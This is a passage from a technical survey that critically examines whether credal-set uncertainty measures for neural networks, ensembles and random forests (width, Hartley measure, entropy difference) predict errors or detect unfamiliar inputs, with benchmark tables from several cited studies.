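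Preparing the data often removes some of the sparse regions too. Detavernier and De Bock dropped continuous features and cases with missing values. Corani and Zaffalon sorted continuous values into a few bins, so that a value unlike any in the training set falls into the same bin as many others. Benchmarks could test scarcity more directly by grouping the test cases by how often their rarest feature value occurs with the predicted class in the training data, then comparing the measures within each group. This would still not test regions that the whole data set lacks.

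Corani and Zaffalon showed that a random split can be misleading when the population changes. They used voting records from the US Congress to predict each member's party from three votes. They deleted two of the votes for one group of members in the training set and for a different group in the test set. Cross-validation on the training set, which repeatedly holds out random cases, estimated the accuracy of naive Bayes at 88.2%, but its accuracy on the test set was 71.4%.

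The credal classifier that varies only the prior returned a single party for every test case, so it gave no warning. The data were plentiful enough to make the prior irrelevant, but they were misleading. The more cautious version, which allows for every possible value of the missing votes, did not settle on a party for 45% of the members. Naive Bayes classified 37.1% of these members correctly, compared with 99.2% of the others.

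## Tests of whether width predicts errors in neural networks

The width of a neural network's credal sets has no guaranteed link to the amount of nearby data, because the network does not count matching cases. Researchers mostly judge width by whether wrong predictions have wider intervals than right ones. Wrong predictions usually do have wider intervals, but in most published comparisons the network's own probability ranks errors at least as well as width does.

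### Random-set networks

An ordinary classifier network assigns a probability to each class. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) introduced random-set networks, which can also assign probability to a set of classes without specifying how it is divided among them.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and for some image the network puts 0.5 on cat alone, 0.1 on ship alone, 0.3 on {cat, dog} and 0.1 on all three classes together. The lower probability of cat is 0.5, the amount on cat alone. The upper probability adds the amounts on all larger sets that contain cat, so it is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The width is the difference, 0.4, which is the total on those larger sets. To choose a class, the network splits each set's probability equally among its members, which gives each class's pignistic probability.

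| Class | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.683 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.183 |
| Ship | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), describes the method in detail. Each output of the network estimates the lower probability of one set, and subtracting the probabilities assigned to its smaller subsets gives the probability assigned to the set itself. In the example, the lower probability of {cat, dog} is 0.8, and subtracting the 0.5 assigned to cat alone leaves 0.3. Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, far too many to learn well, so Manchingal keeps only a few, such as 20 for CIFAR-10. These are the sets whose classes overlap most in the internal features of an ordinary network.

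During training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the true class and 0 if it does not. The loss is cross-entropy, with small penalties for negative probabilities and for totals above 1. Under cross-entropy, the best output for a set is the true probability that the class belongs to it. If an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the ideal outputs are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 1 for the pair. Subtracting the single-class outputs from the pair's output leaves 0 for the pair. The same holds for every other set of two or more classes, so a network that learned the true probabilities perfectly would have a width of 0 everywhere, as would one that had memorised its training labels.

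Width therefore comes from outputs that are inconsistent with any single distribution. These inconsistencies may well be larger where training examples are few, but the loss does not ensure this.

### Correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10

Manchingal plotted the width for the predicted class on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The widths are mostly close to 0 for correct predictions and spread over a wider range for wrong ones. The thesis gives no error-detection score for width, but its overall figures imply a limit on how well width can separate the two groups. The network was right on 93.53% of the images, and the average width was 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.044.

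Even if every correct prediction had a width of 0, the average width of the wrong ones could be at most 0.007/0.0647, or about 0.11. The standard deviation implies that at most about 80 images had a width of 0.5 or more, so at least roughly seven-eighths of the 647 misclassified images had a width below 0.5. Correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 14 to 1, so even a good threshold would flag many correct predictions. For example, if 20% of the wrong predictions and 2% of the correct ones exceeded the threshold, it would flag 129 errors and 187 correct predictions.

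Among the errors, the intervals were widest for birds, cats, deer and dogs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of every class, so a shortage of examples cannot be the reason. The more likely reason is that these animals are hard to tell apart in small photographs. The choice of sets may add to the effect, because Manchingal keeps the sets of overlapping classes, and a class that appears in few of them has fewer ways to get a wide interval.

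The width also depends on the network. On ImageNet's ordinary test images, the average width was 0.238 with ResNet50 and 0.108 with a vision transformer. A measure of how much uncertainty remains given the data should not halve when the data stay the same, although a better network might make better use of them.

### How confidence limits width

Manchingal argues from scatter plots that width, unlike entropy, is clearly not correlated with confidence. For confident predictions, however, the definition of width forces a connection. Every set that contributes to the width has at least two members, so the predicted class gets at most half of its probability. If the width is W, the class can have at most 1 − W on its own and W/2 from the larger sets. Its pignistic probability p is therefore at most 1 − W/2, which means that

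W ≤ 2(1 − p).

The width cannot exceed 0.02 at a confidence of 0.99, but it can reach 0.8 at a confidence of 0.6. Most CIFAR-10 predictions in the thesis's plot have high confidence and a small width.

Ensembles have a similar limit. If M models give a class an average probability of p, their range is at most M(1 − p). Ten models that average 0.99 can differ by at most 0.10, which happens when nine of them give 1 and the last gives 0.90. Ten models that average 0.5 can cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The range is also at most M·p, so it is equally limited when p is near 0.

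Width can therefore predict errors without containing any information beyond confidence. For example, the decalibration method of Hofman and colleagues shifts a network's scores by the same constants on every input, so its width cannot indicate where data are sparse. Its intervals are still much wider around a probability of 0.5 than around 0.99. If the network's probabilities are roughly right, errors will be more common where the intervals are wider, and a plot of widths for correct and incorrect predictions would make the method look successful. With two classes and equal shifts in both directions, width will rank predictions exactly as well as confidence does.

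Models that agree on a wrong answer also give a narrow interval, and this can happen with an ensemble of ReLU networks far from its training data. This is a serious problem for a remedy against overconfidence, because confident errors are the most important to detect and leave the least room for a wide interval.

### Width in random-set language models

*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) directly compared width with confidence. The researchers turned two open language models into random-set classifiers for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four possible answers. They trained the classifiers on 10,178 questions, tested them on another 1,273, and calculated how well two scores separated wrong answers from right ones.

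| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, width | AUROC, low probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 49.3% | 0.634 | 0.680 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 0.598 | 0.671 |

Width predicted errors better than chance with both models, but worse than the probability the classifier already provides. Each model made more than 600 errors, so the result does not depend on a few questions.

One possible reason is the step that turns the raw outputs into valid probabilities. In six versions of the classifier, every prediction contained negative values before correction. Achara and colleagues set these to 0. On 95.8% to 99.9% of the questions, depending on the version, the values for sets of up to three answers then added up to more than 1. They scaled those values down to a total of 1, which left nothing for the set of all four answers. A random-set classifier represents complete ignorance by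 assigning probability to that set, which these classifiers almost never did.

The scaling also makes an answer's width depend on sets that do not contain it. Suppose {B, C} and {A} each have a value of 0.6. Dividing by their total of 1.2 gives C a width of 0.5. If the value for {A} rises to 0.9, the total becomes 1.5 and the width of C falls to 0.4, even though the value for {B, C} is still 0.6.

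The researchers mainly wanted to find which words in a question produce the width. They used Expected Gradients, a method that moves step by step from the numerical representations of other questions towards those of the question being analysed. At each step it measures how sensitive the width is to each token (a word or part of a word), and a token's score is the average over many steps. To check the method, they blanked out the highest-scoring token in 100 questions per model. This changed the width by 0.038 more than blanking out a random token did in SmolLM3, and by 0.045 more in Llama. The method therefore finds tokens that affect the width, but Achara and colleagues caution that this does not show that the tokens are medically relevant or that width measures epistemic uncertainty.

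A smaller test raises doubts about the second point. The researchers wrote pairs of questions about fictional diseases, one with a distinguishing test result and one without, and trained a separate classifier on them. In the four pairs they examined, adding the result reduced the width by 0.48 to 0.63. Both questions in a pair went through the same classifier, so the extra width came from information missing from the question. A doctor could remove that uncertainty by ordering the test, whereas more training examples might not help. The evidence is weak, though, because a later check showed that the classifier could use the order of the answers as a shortcut.

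The same pairs show how an explanation of width can go wrong. The method needs both versions to have the same length, so the researchers cut and padded the version without the test result. In one pair, this turned a fall in width of 0.479 into a rise of 0.003. The token scores then added up almost perfectly to the rise, although the researchers wanted to explain the fall.

### Credal measures from conformal predictions

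A conformal method can produce a credal set from a network that gives ordinary probabilities. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) start with a p-value for each label, which is roughly the share of calibration examples whose true label fitted the network's prediction at least as badly as this label does. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 for some image, and the true label got 0.1 or less in 29 of 99 calibration examples. The p-value of "dog" is then (1 + 29)/(99 + 1) = 0.30.

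The researchers raise the largest p-value to 1 and use the p-values as upper probabilities. The credal set contains every distribution in which no group of labels has more probability than the largest p-value in the group. If the p-values are 1 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.04 for ship, dog and ship together can have a probability of at most 0.30, so cat's probability lies between 0.70 and 1. The width of this interval is 0.30, the second-largest p-value, and Chau and colleagues prove that no event has a wider interval under such a credal set.

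The usual conformal summary is the number of labels with a p-value above a chosen error level. At a level of 0.05, the example gives {cat, dog}, a set of size 2. An image with p-values of 1, 0.08 and 0.04 also gives a set of size 2, although its width is only 0.08. The generalised Hartley measure, another credal measure, uses all the p-values by averaging the base-2 logarithm of the set size over every error level from 0 to 1. It is 0.32 for the first image and 0.10 for the second.

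Chau and colleagues compared these measures on seven combinations of data set and network. For each combination, they kept the network fixed and randomly split the images into calibration and test sets ten times. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, using one minus a label's probability as the measure of how badly the label fits. The set-size column shows the best result from three error levels, chosen separately for each row.

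| Data set | Width | Hartley | Set size | Entropy | One minus top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.781 | 0.730 | 0.824 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.810 | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| ImageNetV2, ResNetv2-50 | 0.792 | 0.848 | 0.827 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| ImageNetV2, ResNet-18 | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.838 |
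| CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.908 |

The Hartley measure beats set size in every row, which is good evidence that using a single error level discards useful information. The results against the top probability are mixed. The Hartley measure is better in four rows and width in three, and several differences are tiny. Width is much worse on ImageNetV2 with ResNet-18.

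The large gain on Caltech-101 comes from the second-highest class probability, which any ordinary network provides, and not from imprecision. With this measure of fit, width rises with the second-highest probability, so the two rank images in the same order, apart from ties, and both have an AUROC of 0.888. The second-highest probability can predict errors better than the top probability when a network spreads small amounts of probability over many implausible classes. Suppose one image has a top probability of 0.5 and no other class above 0.02, while another image has two classes at 0.6 and 0.4. The top probability ranks the first image as less reliable, although only the second has a plausible alternative class.

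The Caltech-101 network may well have spread its probability in this way, since it trained for only five passes through 3,030 images. Chau and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling, which might have helped because, with more than two classes, it can change the order of images ranked by top probability or by entropy.

They also report the correlation between each measure and an indicator that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Across the seven combinations, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.53 for width and from 0.49 to 0.60 for the Hartley measure. These figures are hard to interpret because they depend on how a measure spaces out its values, which makes no difference to someone who rejects the least reliable predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the correlation was 0.52 for width but 0.35 for the second-highest probability, although the two rank the images almost identically.

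The results for accuracy after rejection were similar to those for AUROC. On the four main data sets, average accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 90% was 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points higher with the Hartley measure than with the best set size. Compared with the best measure taken from the class probabilities, the Hartley measure's average accuracy was 1.20 points higher on ImageNetV2 with ResNetv2-50, 0.14 points higher on Caltech-101, the same on CIFAR-100 and slightly lower on Tiny ImageNet.

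Even these gains depend on how the method measures fit. Chau and colleagues tried three other measures of fit, all based on a label's rank or on the total probability of the labels above it. With each one, the top probability detected errors better than all five credal measures they tested in all seven combinations. They describe the credal measures as summaries of total uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels as well as a lack of data.

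### Distances between members of a credal set

With more than two classes, the width for the predicted class can fail to reflect differences between the distributions in the credal set over the other classes. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, measure epistemic uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With two classes, this measure is half the width.

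They define total uncertainty as one minus the largest of the classes' lower probabilities. For ranking predictions, their aleatoric measure is one minus the highest probability that any member gives to any class, with a second value to break ties. If the probability of recovery lies between 0.6 and 0.9, total uncertainty is 0.4 and the aleatoric part is 0.1. The difference, 0.3, is the width of the interval.

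Their largest test used tabular data and random forests, which are collections of decision trees. For each of 64 data sets, they trained ten forests with different settings and used the range of the forests' predictions as the credal set. The table gives the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve, in percent.

| Measure | Up to 10 classes (59 data sets) | More than 10 classes (5 data sets) |
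|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, distance | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| Total, distance | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Epistemic, distance | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| Epistemic, Hartley | 87.1 | – |
| Epistemic, entropy difference | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The aleatoric measure, which is in effect the confidence of the most confident forest, ranked errors best. The size of the credal set did worse, and adding it to the aleatoric measure, as the total does in the two-class case, lowered the average area. Many errors in these data sets probably come from overlapping classes, which the size of the set is not meant to detect.

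The entropy difference, the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, did worst. Entropy changes quickly near certainty and slowly near one half, so confident predictions tend to have larger differences, whereas greater width usually goes with less confidence. The intervals [0.5, 0.6] and [0.9, 1] have the same width, but their entropy differences are 0.03 and 0.47 bits. A user who rejects the largest differences first may therefore discard confident predictions and keep near-ties.

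González-García and colleagues also tested their measures on ensembles of ten published networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The measures were competitive with those based on entropy and the Hartley measure, and are quicker to compute because they need only the distances between pairs of members. But one bad member can make the measures useless.

To demonstrate this, the researchers added a model that always gives probability 1 to the same class. Suppose that class is "shirt" in a set of clothing images. If the good networks all give "boot" a probability of 1 for one picture, they give "shirt" 0, and the largest distance is 1. If they all give "shirt" 0.01 for another picture, the largest distance is 0.99, so the second prediction counts as more reliable even though it is less certain. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, accuracy fell as the researchers rejected the supposedly least reliable predictions.

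### Comparing predictions with equal confidence

Achara and colleagues compare width with the probability of the chosen answer, and Chau and colleagues compare it with the top probability, the second-highest probability and entropy. González-García and colleagues compare only summaries of the same credal sets, and Manchingal compares width with entropy mainly on unfamiliar inputs. In direct comparisons with the top probability, width does worse on both language models and better on three of the seven image tests, but only with one of the four ways of measuring fit. The second-highest probability does as well as width in those three tests. The evidence that the Hartley measure adds information is stronger, particularly on ImageNetV2 with ResNetv2-50, where its AUROC is 0.014 higher than that of any measure taken from the class probabilities.

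A measure that ranks errors less well than confidence does can still improve the ranking when combined with confidence. Suppose two ensembles of ten models both give an average probability of 0.99. In the first, every model gives 0.99, and in the second, nine give 1 and one gives 0.90. If predictions of the second kind were wrong more often, width would add information that the average lacks. Corani and Zaffalon made a similar comparison with naive Bayes when they separated confident predictions into decided and undecided ones. None of the four neural network and ensemble studies reports such a comparison.

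Such a test would need a large number of confident errors, which accurate networks rarely make on standard test sets. It would also have to compare predictions that match in more than their top probability. Two predictions can both have a top probability of 0.6 while the second-highest is 0.4 in one and 0.05 in the other, and the conformal width will be larger for the first. If predictions like the first are wrong more often, the ordinary probabilities already explain why.

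## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and against known label probabilities

An ordinary test set contains few inputs from poorly sampled regions, and one label per input is not enough to check whether a credal set contains the true label probabilities. Researchers therefore use two other tests. In out-of-distribution detection, they mix familiar test images with images from another data set and check whether the unfamiliar images get larger credal sets. In a coverage test, they have many people label each input, treat the share of people who chose each label as that label's probability, and check whether the credal set contains the resulting probabilities.

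Many detection experiments train a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and use photos of house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. For coverage tests, CIFAR-10H adds about 51 human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### The entropy-difference score

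Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires one uncertainty score per credal set. The usual choice is the entropy difference, which is the set's highest (upper) entropy minus its lowest (lower) entropy. If the probability of recovery lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the upper entropy is 0.971 bits (at 0.6), the lower entropy is 0.469 bits (at 0.9), and the score is 0.502 bits. The table shows how the score changes as an interval of the same width moves.

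| Interval | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.35, 0.65] | 1.000 | 0.934 | 0.066 |
| [0.6, 0.9] | 0.971 | 0.469 | 0.502 |
| [0.7, 1] | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |

Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker objected in 2022 that moving a set towards equal probabilities lowers its score, even though the intervals keep their length. Löhr and colleagues relay this criticism in their paper on risk-averse decisions.

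The flaw does not always hurt detection. Löhr and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and compared the entropy difference with average interval width on six unfamiliar data sets. With the credal wrapper, which takes each class's lowest and highest probability across an ensemble, the entropy difference had an average AUROC of 0.939 and width had 0.927. With decalibration, which uses a single network, the entropy difference did worse, at 0.882 against 0.911 for width.

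### Plausible intervals from a single network

Hofman and colleagues designed decalibration for models that are too large to train several times. It shifts one network's score for a class as far as the relative likelihood of the training labels allows. The logarithm of that likelihood is concave in the shift, so the allowed shifts form a single interval. Finding both ends of the interval for each of ten classes takes 20 numerical searches. The credal set contains every distribution that fits within the resulting probability intervals.

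Suppose a model gives each of 10 patients a recovery probability of 0.8, and 8 recover. With a cutoff of 0.15, the shift for recovery can range from about −1.37 to 1.87, so the probability of 0.8 becomes [0.50, 0.96], which is exactly the relative-likelihood interval for 8 recoveries out of 10. The same shifts turn a probability of 0.99 into [0.962, 0.998], even for a patient unlike any of the ten.

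Hofman and colleagues shift one class at a time because finding the lower probabilities is much harder when all the classes can move together. This restriction can only make the intervals narrower. In return, the method needs only the model's class scores, so they could apply it to TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, and to CLIP, which matches images with text. They lacked CLIP's original training data, so they computed the likelihood on CIFAR-10's training images.

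### Detection scores and training time for decalibration

The next table compares decalibration with four methods that train several networks. The training times are for ensembles of ten networks. Credal ensembling uses all mixtures of the networks' predictions, and the Bayesian version trains networks with different priors.

| Method | Training time | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
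| Decalibration, cutoff 1 | 36 minutes | 0.894 | 0.868 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 211 minutes | 0.917 | 0.901 |
| Credal wrapper | 356 minutes | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Credal ensembling | 356 minutes | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 497 minutes | 0.907 | 0.880 |

Decalibration takes a tenth of the credal wrapper's training time but detects unfamiliar images less well. Its best detection score comes from a cutoff of 1, the setting in which the credal set is closest to a single ordinary prediction. This cutoff admits only the best-fitting model, so in theory each credal set contains a single distribution and every score is 0. In practice, the trained network is probably not quite the best-fitting model, so some tiny shifts still pass the cutoff. With shifts this small, the entropy difference measures little more than how sensitive the network's own entropy is to a small change.

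Detection gets worse as the cutoff falls and the sets grow. On SVHN the AUROC is 0.744 at a cutoff of 0.8, 0.415 at 0.6 and 0.303 at 0.4, which is well below the chance level of 0.5. One likely reason is that the entropy difference has a maximum. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives a familiar image a probability of 0.9999 and an unfamiliar one 0.9. With shifts of 0.5 in each direction, the entropy differences are 0.001 for the familiar image and 0.28 for the unfamiliar one, so the unfamiliar image correctly has the larger difference. With shifts of 10, both intervals cover almost the whole range from 0.5 to 1. Both differences are then nearly 1 bit, and the familiar image has the slightly larger one.

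Deep deterministic uncertainty is another method that needs only one network. It measures how densely the training images surround a new image in the network's internal features. It had an AUROC of 0.973 on SVHN and 0.873 on CIFAR-100. Decalibration did better on Fashion-MNIST, at 0.933 against 0.892.

### Coverage of annotators' label probabilities

Alongside coverage, Hofman and colleagues report efficiency, which is one minus the average interval width over all classes. With ten classes, high efficiency is easy to reach. If two classes have intervals of width 0.4 and the other eight have width 0, the average is 0.08 and the efficiency is 0.92.

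Decalibration did better on this test than on detection. On CIFAR-10, its sets were smaller than the relative-likelihood ensemble's at high coverage and about the same size at medium coverage. It also beat the credal wrapper and the Bayesian version on both measures. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how two sentences relate, it matched the best ensemble method at high and at low coverage. It also has a practical advantage, because changing its cutoff gives the whole range of coverage, while most of the ensembles reach only low coverage.

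Annotator frequencies are only estimates of label probabilities, but the test treats them as exact. Suppose 15 people label an image and each has a 50% chance of choosing "cat". An interval of [0.37, 0.63], centred on the true probability, would contain the observed frequency only 70% of the time. A model that output the true probabilities as single values, with no interval around them, would almost always fail. Unanimous images are also a problem, because one class then has a frequency of exactly 1, which a softmax network can approach but never reach.

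In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) allow an error of 0.005 when they check whether a set contains the annotators' frequencies. Coverage was still low on three smaller image collections. The last column gives the average distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the annotators' frequencies, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event.

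| Data set | Method | Coverage | Average width | Distance from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone images | Credal wrapper | 2.9% | 0.138 | 0.220 |
| Mouse bone images | Relative likelihood | 4.5% | 0.157 | 0.239 |
| Quality of MRI scans | Credal wrapper | 23.3% | 0.126 | 0.171 |
| Quality of MRI scans | Relative likelihood | 83.3% | 0.669 | 0.207 |
| Artificial shapes | Credal wrapper | 29.6% | 0.120 | 0.201 |
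| Artificial shapes | Relative likelihood | 8.4% | 0.088 | 0.298 |

The MRI task has two classes, so its figures are the easiest to interpret. An interval of width 0.126 reaches about 0.06 to either side of its midpoint, but the mean prediction differs from the annotators' label probabilities by 0.17 on average, so the wrapper's intervals are too narrow for its errors. The relative-likelihood ensemble covers 83% of the scans, but its intervals span two-thirds of the possible range. These percentages are rough because the MRI test set has only about 60 scans.

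Annotation noise explains part of the low coverage on the mouse bone images, which have about 15 labels each. It can't explain why the relative-likelihood ensemble has the highest coverage on the MRI scans and the lowest on the artificial shapes. How much the networks in an ensemble differ evidently depends on the task, but doesn't correspond to how large their errors are.

Nobody has collected repeated labels for tabular data, so Hofman and colleagues fitted a random forest to each data set and treated its predictions as the true label probabilities. They then drew new labels from these probabilities and gave those labels to TabPFN. The resulting intervals were narrow and often contained the forest's probabilities. This design could test sparse regions directly, since the experimenter knows the true probabilities at every input and can count the training rows nearby, but Hofman and colleagues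 report only averages.

### Ensembles trained on their hardest examples

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between the networks in an ordinary ensemble mostly reflects randomness in training. Their method, CreDRO, instead trains each network with distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for the worst of several possible populations. CreDRO assumes a different degree of population change for each network.

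At each step, a network computes its loss on a batch of examples and learns only from those with the highest loss. With five networks and batches of 128, the first learns from the 64 highest-loss examples, the next from 80, then 96 and 112, and the last from all 128. Hard examples may belong to groups that are rare in the training data, so the networks should disagree most where the outcome depends on how much weight such groups get. The credal set uses each class's lowest and highest probability across the networks, as in the credal wrapper.

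Wang and colleagues also trained the robust ensemble without turning it into credal sets, which separates the effect of the robust training from that of the credal sets. The table gives the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images.

| Score | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement between networks | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| Entropy difference of the credal set | 0.916 | 0.925 |

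Each change adds about one point. But Löhr and colleagues did not reproduce the gain from robust training when they reimplemented the method with ten networks. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.918, the same as the credal wrapper's, and the two differed by at most 0.004 on six unfamiliar data sets.

The evidence for robust training is stronger when some training labels are wrong, even though mislabelled images also have high losses and the method might be expected to concentrate on them. When Wang and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.836 for CreDRO, 0.817 for the credal wrapper and 0.789 for a version that learned from randomly chosen examples instead of the hardest ones. The result therefore depends on which examples are chosen, not just on using fewer of them.

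Wang and colleagues also tested CreDRO on images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. The networks trained on slides from three hospitals that used one make of scanner, and the test slides came from two other hospitals with different scanners. Once the predictions with the highest epistemic uncertainty were rejected, CreDRO was more accurate on the rest than an ordinary ensemble. An older credal method, whose networks output lower and upper probabilities directly, became less accurate as it rejected more predictions. Because the test slides have correct labels, this result is more informative about errors than detection scores are. Wang and colleagues did not compare rejection by epistemic uncertainty with rejection by the networks' ordinary confidence.

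### The same networks with and without a credal set

In the *probly* benchmark, the credal wrapper reuses the ten networks of the ordinary ensemble, so any difference between the two comes from how they process the same predictions. In the table, "near" data sets resemble the training images and "far" ones do not. The last column is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve on ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, rejection |
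|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |

The wrapper is better than the ensemble at detection in all four columns, by 0.008 to 0.024, but slightly worse at rejecting errors on ImageNet. That second difference may come partly from the predictions themselves, because the ensemble averages its networks' predictions while the wrapper picks a point between each class's lower and upper probability.

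The improvement in detection may not come from using a set of probabilities. The ordinary ensemble's score averages over its networks, while the entropy difference depends on the extremes. Suppose nine networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.6. The ensemble's score is 0.11 bits and the entropy difference is 0.89 bits. If a second network also gives 0.6, the ensemble's score rises to 0.17 bits and the entropy difference stays the same. A score that rises sharply when one network differs may suit detection, because networks rarely disagree even slightly on familiar images.

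Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two credal sets built from the same networks. If two networks predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), a set defined by the class intervals includes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which is not a mixture of the two predictions. Including such distributions raised the AUROC on every data set, by up to one point with five networks and by less with twenty.

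The choice of score can matter far more than the choice between a set and an average. Hofman and colleagues also scored the ordinary ensemble by how much its networks disagree about the most probable class. This lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.901 to 0.799, because the score is 0 whenever all the networks choose the same class. Decalibration did badly throughout the benchmark, with AUROCs between 0.600 and 0.678. However, it ran at a cutoff of 0.5, and its own paper had reported worse-than-chance detection at cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6.

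The benchmark also tests epistemic uncertainty through active learning, in which a model chooses which inputs people should label next. The test assumes that labels help most where data are lacking, so a good epistemic score should pick out the most useful inputs. On an artificial tabular dataset with five classes, choosing inputs at random gave an average accuracy of 0.875 over the course of training. Choosing those with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes gave 0.890. The credal wrapper's epistemic score gave 0.837 and the ordinary ensemble's gave 0.783, both worse than random choice. These results don't prove that the scores miss sparse regions, because even a score that identified the most isolated inputs perfectly could do worse than random choice, since labels there improve predictions for very few test cases.

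### Credal sets that depend on nearby training data

Löhr and colleagues' credal sets for risk-averse decisions widen when few training examples have internal features similar to the input's. The method needs only one trained network and compares each input with its 200 nearest training examples.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, these sets detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.918 for the credal wrapper. The difference was much larger for networks trained to classify blood cells.

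| Unfamiliar images | Credal wrapper | Sets based on nearby data |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.773 | 0.906 |
| Kidney cells | 0.440 | 0.999 |
| Skin lesions | 0.637 | 0.962 |
| Retinas | 0.067 | 0.995 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.025 | 0.983 |

An AUROC of 0.025 means that the wrapper gave an ultrasound image a lower uncertainty score than a blood cell image 97.5% of the time. For each ultrasound image, the networks must have predicted the same blood cell type with high confidence. Theory predicts this failure for ensembles on inputs far from their training data, and here it occurred with real images.

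Löhr and colleagues also blurred and otherwise corrupted the blood cell images at five levels of severity. As accuracy fell, the ensembles' sets hardly grew, while the sets based on nearby data grew substantially. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

They then tested whether the sets lead to better decisions. On corrupted images of colon tissue, they turned each credal set into one cautious distribution and averaged the log loss over the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of predictions. At every severity of corruption, their method did at least as well as every alternative, including the credal wrapper with the same decision rule. Its average loss over all predictions was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

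These experiments do not compare the credal set with the evidence itself, which is the weighted count of nearby examples. When this count is close to 0, the credal set includes almost every distribution, so the count alone might detect unfamiliar images just as well. The set would then be useful for decisions but would not improve detection.

### Uncertainty about labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong test for these methods. As Löhr and colleagues summarise the argument, Bayesian and ensemble methods measure uncertainty about an input's label, not whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, a good model trained on photographs of cats and dogs should be confident about a pencil sketch of a cat, because the label is obvious. A detection test would count that confidence as a mistake, because the sketch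 is unlike anything in the training data. The test would also penalise uncertainty about a photograph of a rare dog breed, which belongs to the familiar distribution, even though the model may have good reason to be unsure of the label.

Löhr and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter. They reply that their sets, unlike those of ensembles, are based on an explicit comparison of the input with the training data. This answers part of the objection, since the sets do measure familiarity. But the method assumes that an unfamiliar input has an uncertain label. If the sketch has unusual internal features, it gets a wide set even if its label is not in doubt.

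Hofman and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in defence of credal sets. They argue that a credal set describes uncertainty about label probabilities, which a decision maker can use directly, whereas it is unclear how a decision maker should use a measure of familiarity. They accept that detection is only a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

### Other data sets as a proxy for sparse regions

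Unlike images in a sparse region of CIFAR-10, such as rare kinds of aeroplane, house numbers have no correct label among the ten classes. Testing on them therefore cannot show whether confident predictions are wrong more often than their probabilities imply. A model may also classify a rare kind of aeroplane well because it shares most of its features with common ones. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in both content and style, which can make them easier to detect as unfamiliar than an aeroplane with an unusual shape.

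Some data sets have the opposite problem of containing familiar things. ImageNet includes many photographs of dogs, and dogs are a CIFAR-10 class. Unless the experimenters remove these photographs, a network scores worse for confidently and correctly recognising a dog. For networks trained on ImageNet, the *probly* benchmark uses NINCO, a collection whose creators checked every image by hand to exclude objects from the training classes.

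A closer test would keep the classes and the population fixed and vary only the number of training examples in one region. Löhr and colleagues nearly do this in a small driving simulation. A car can take a direct road through three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a long detour. The training data contain 1,000 observations of every safe square but only k of each hazardous one, with k between 1 and 50.

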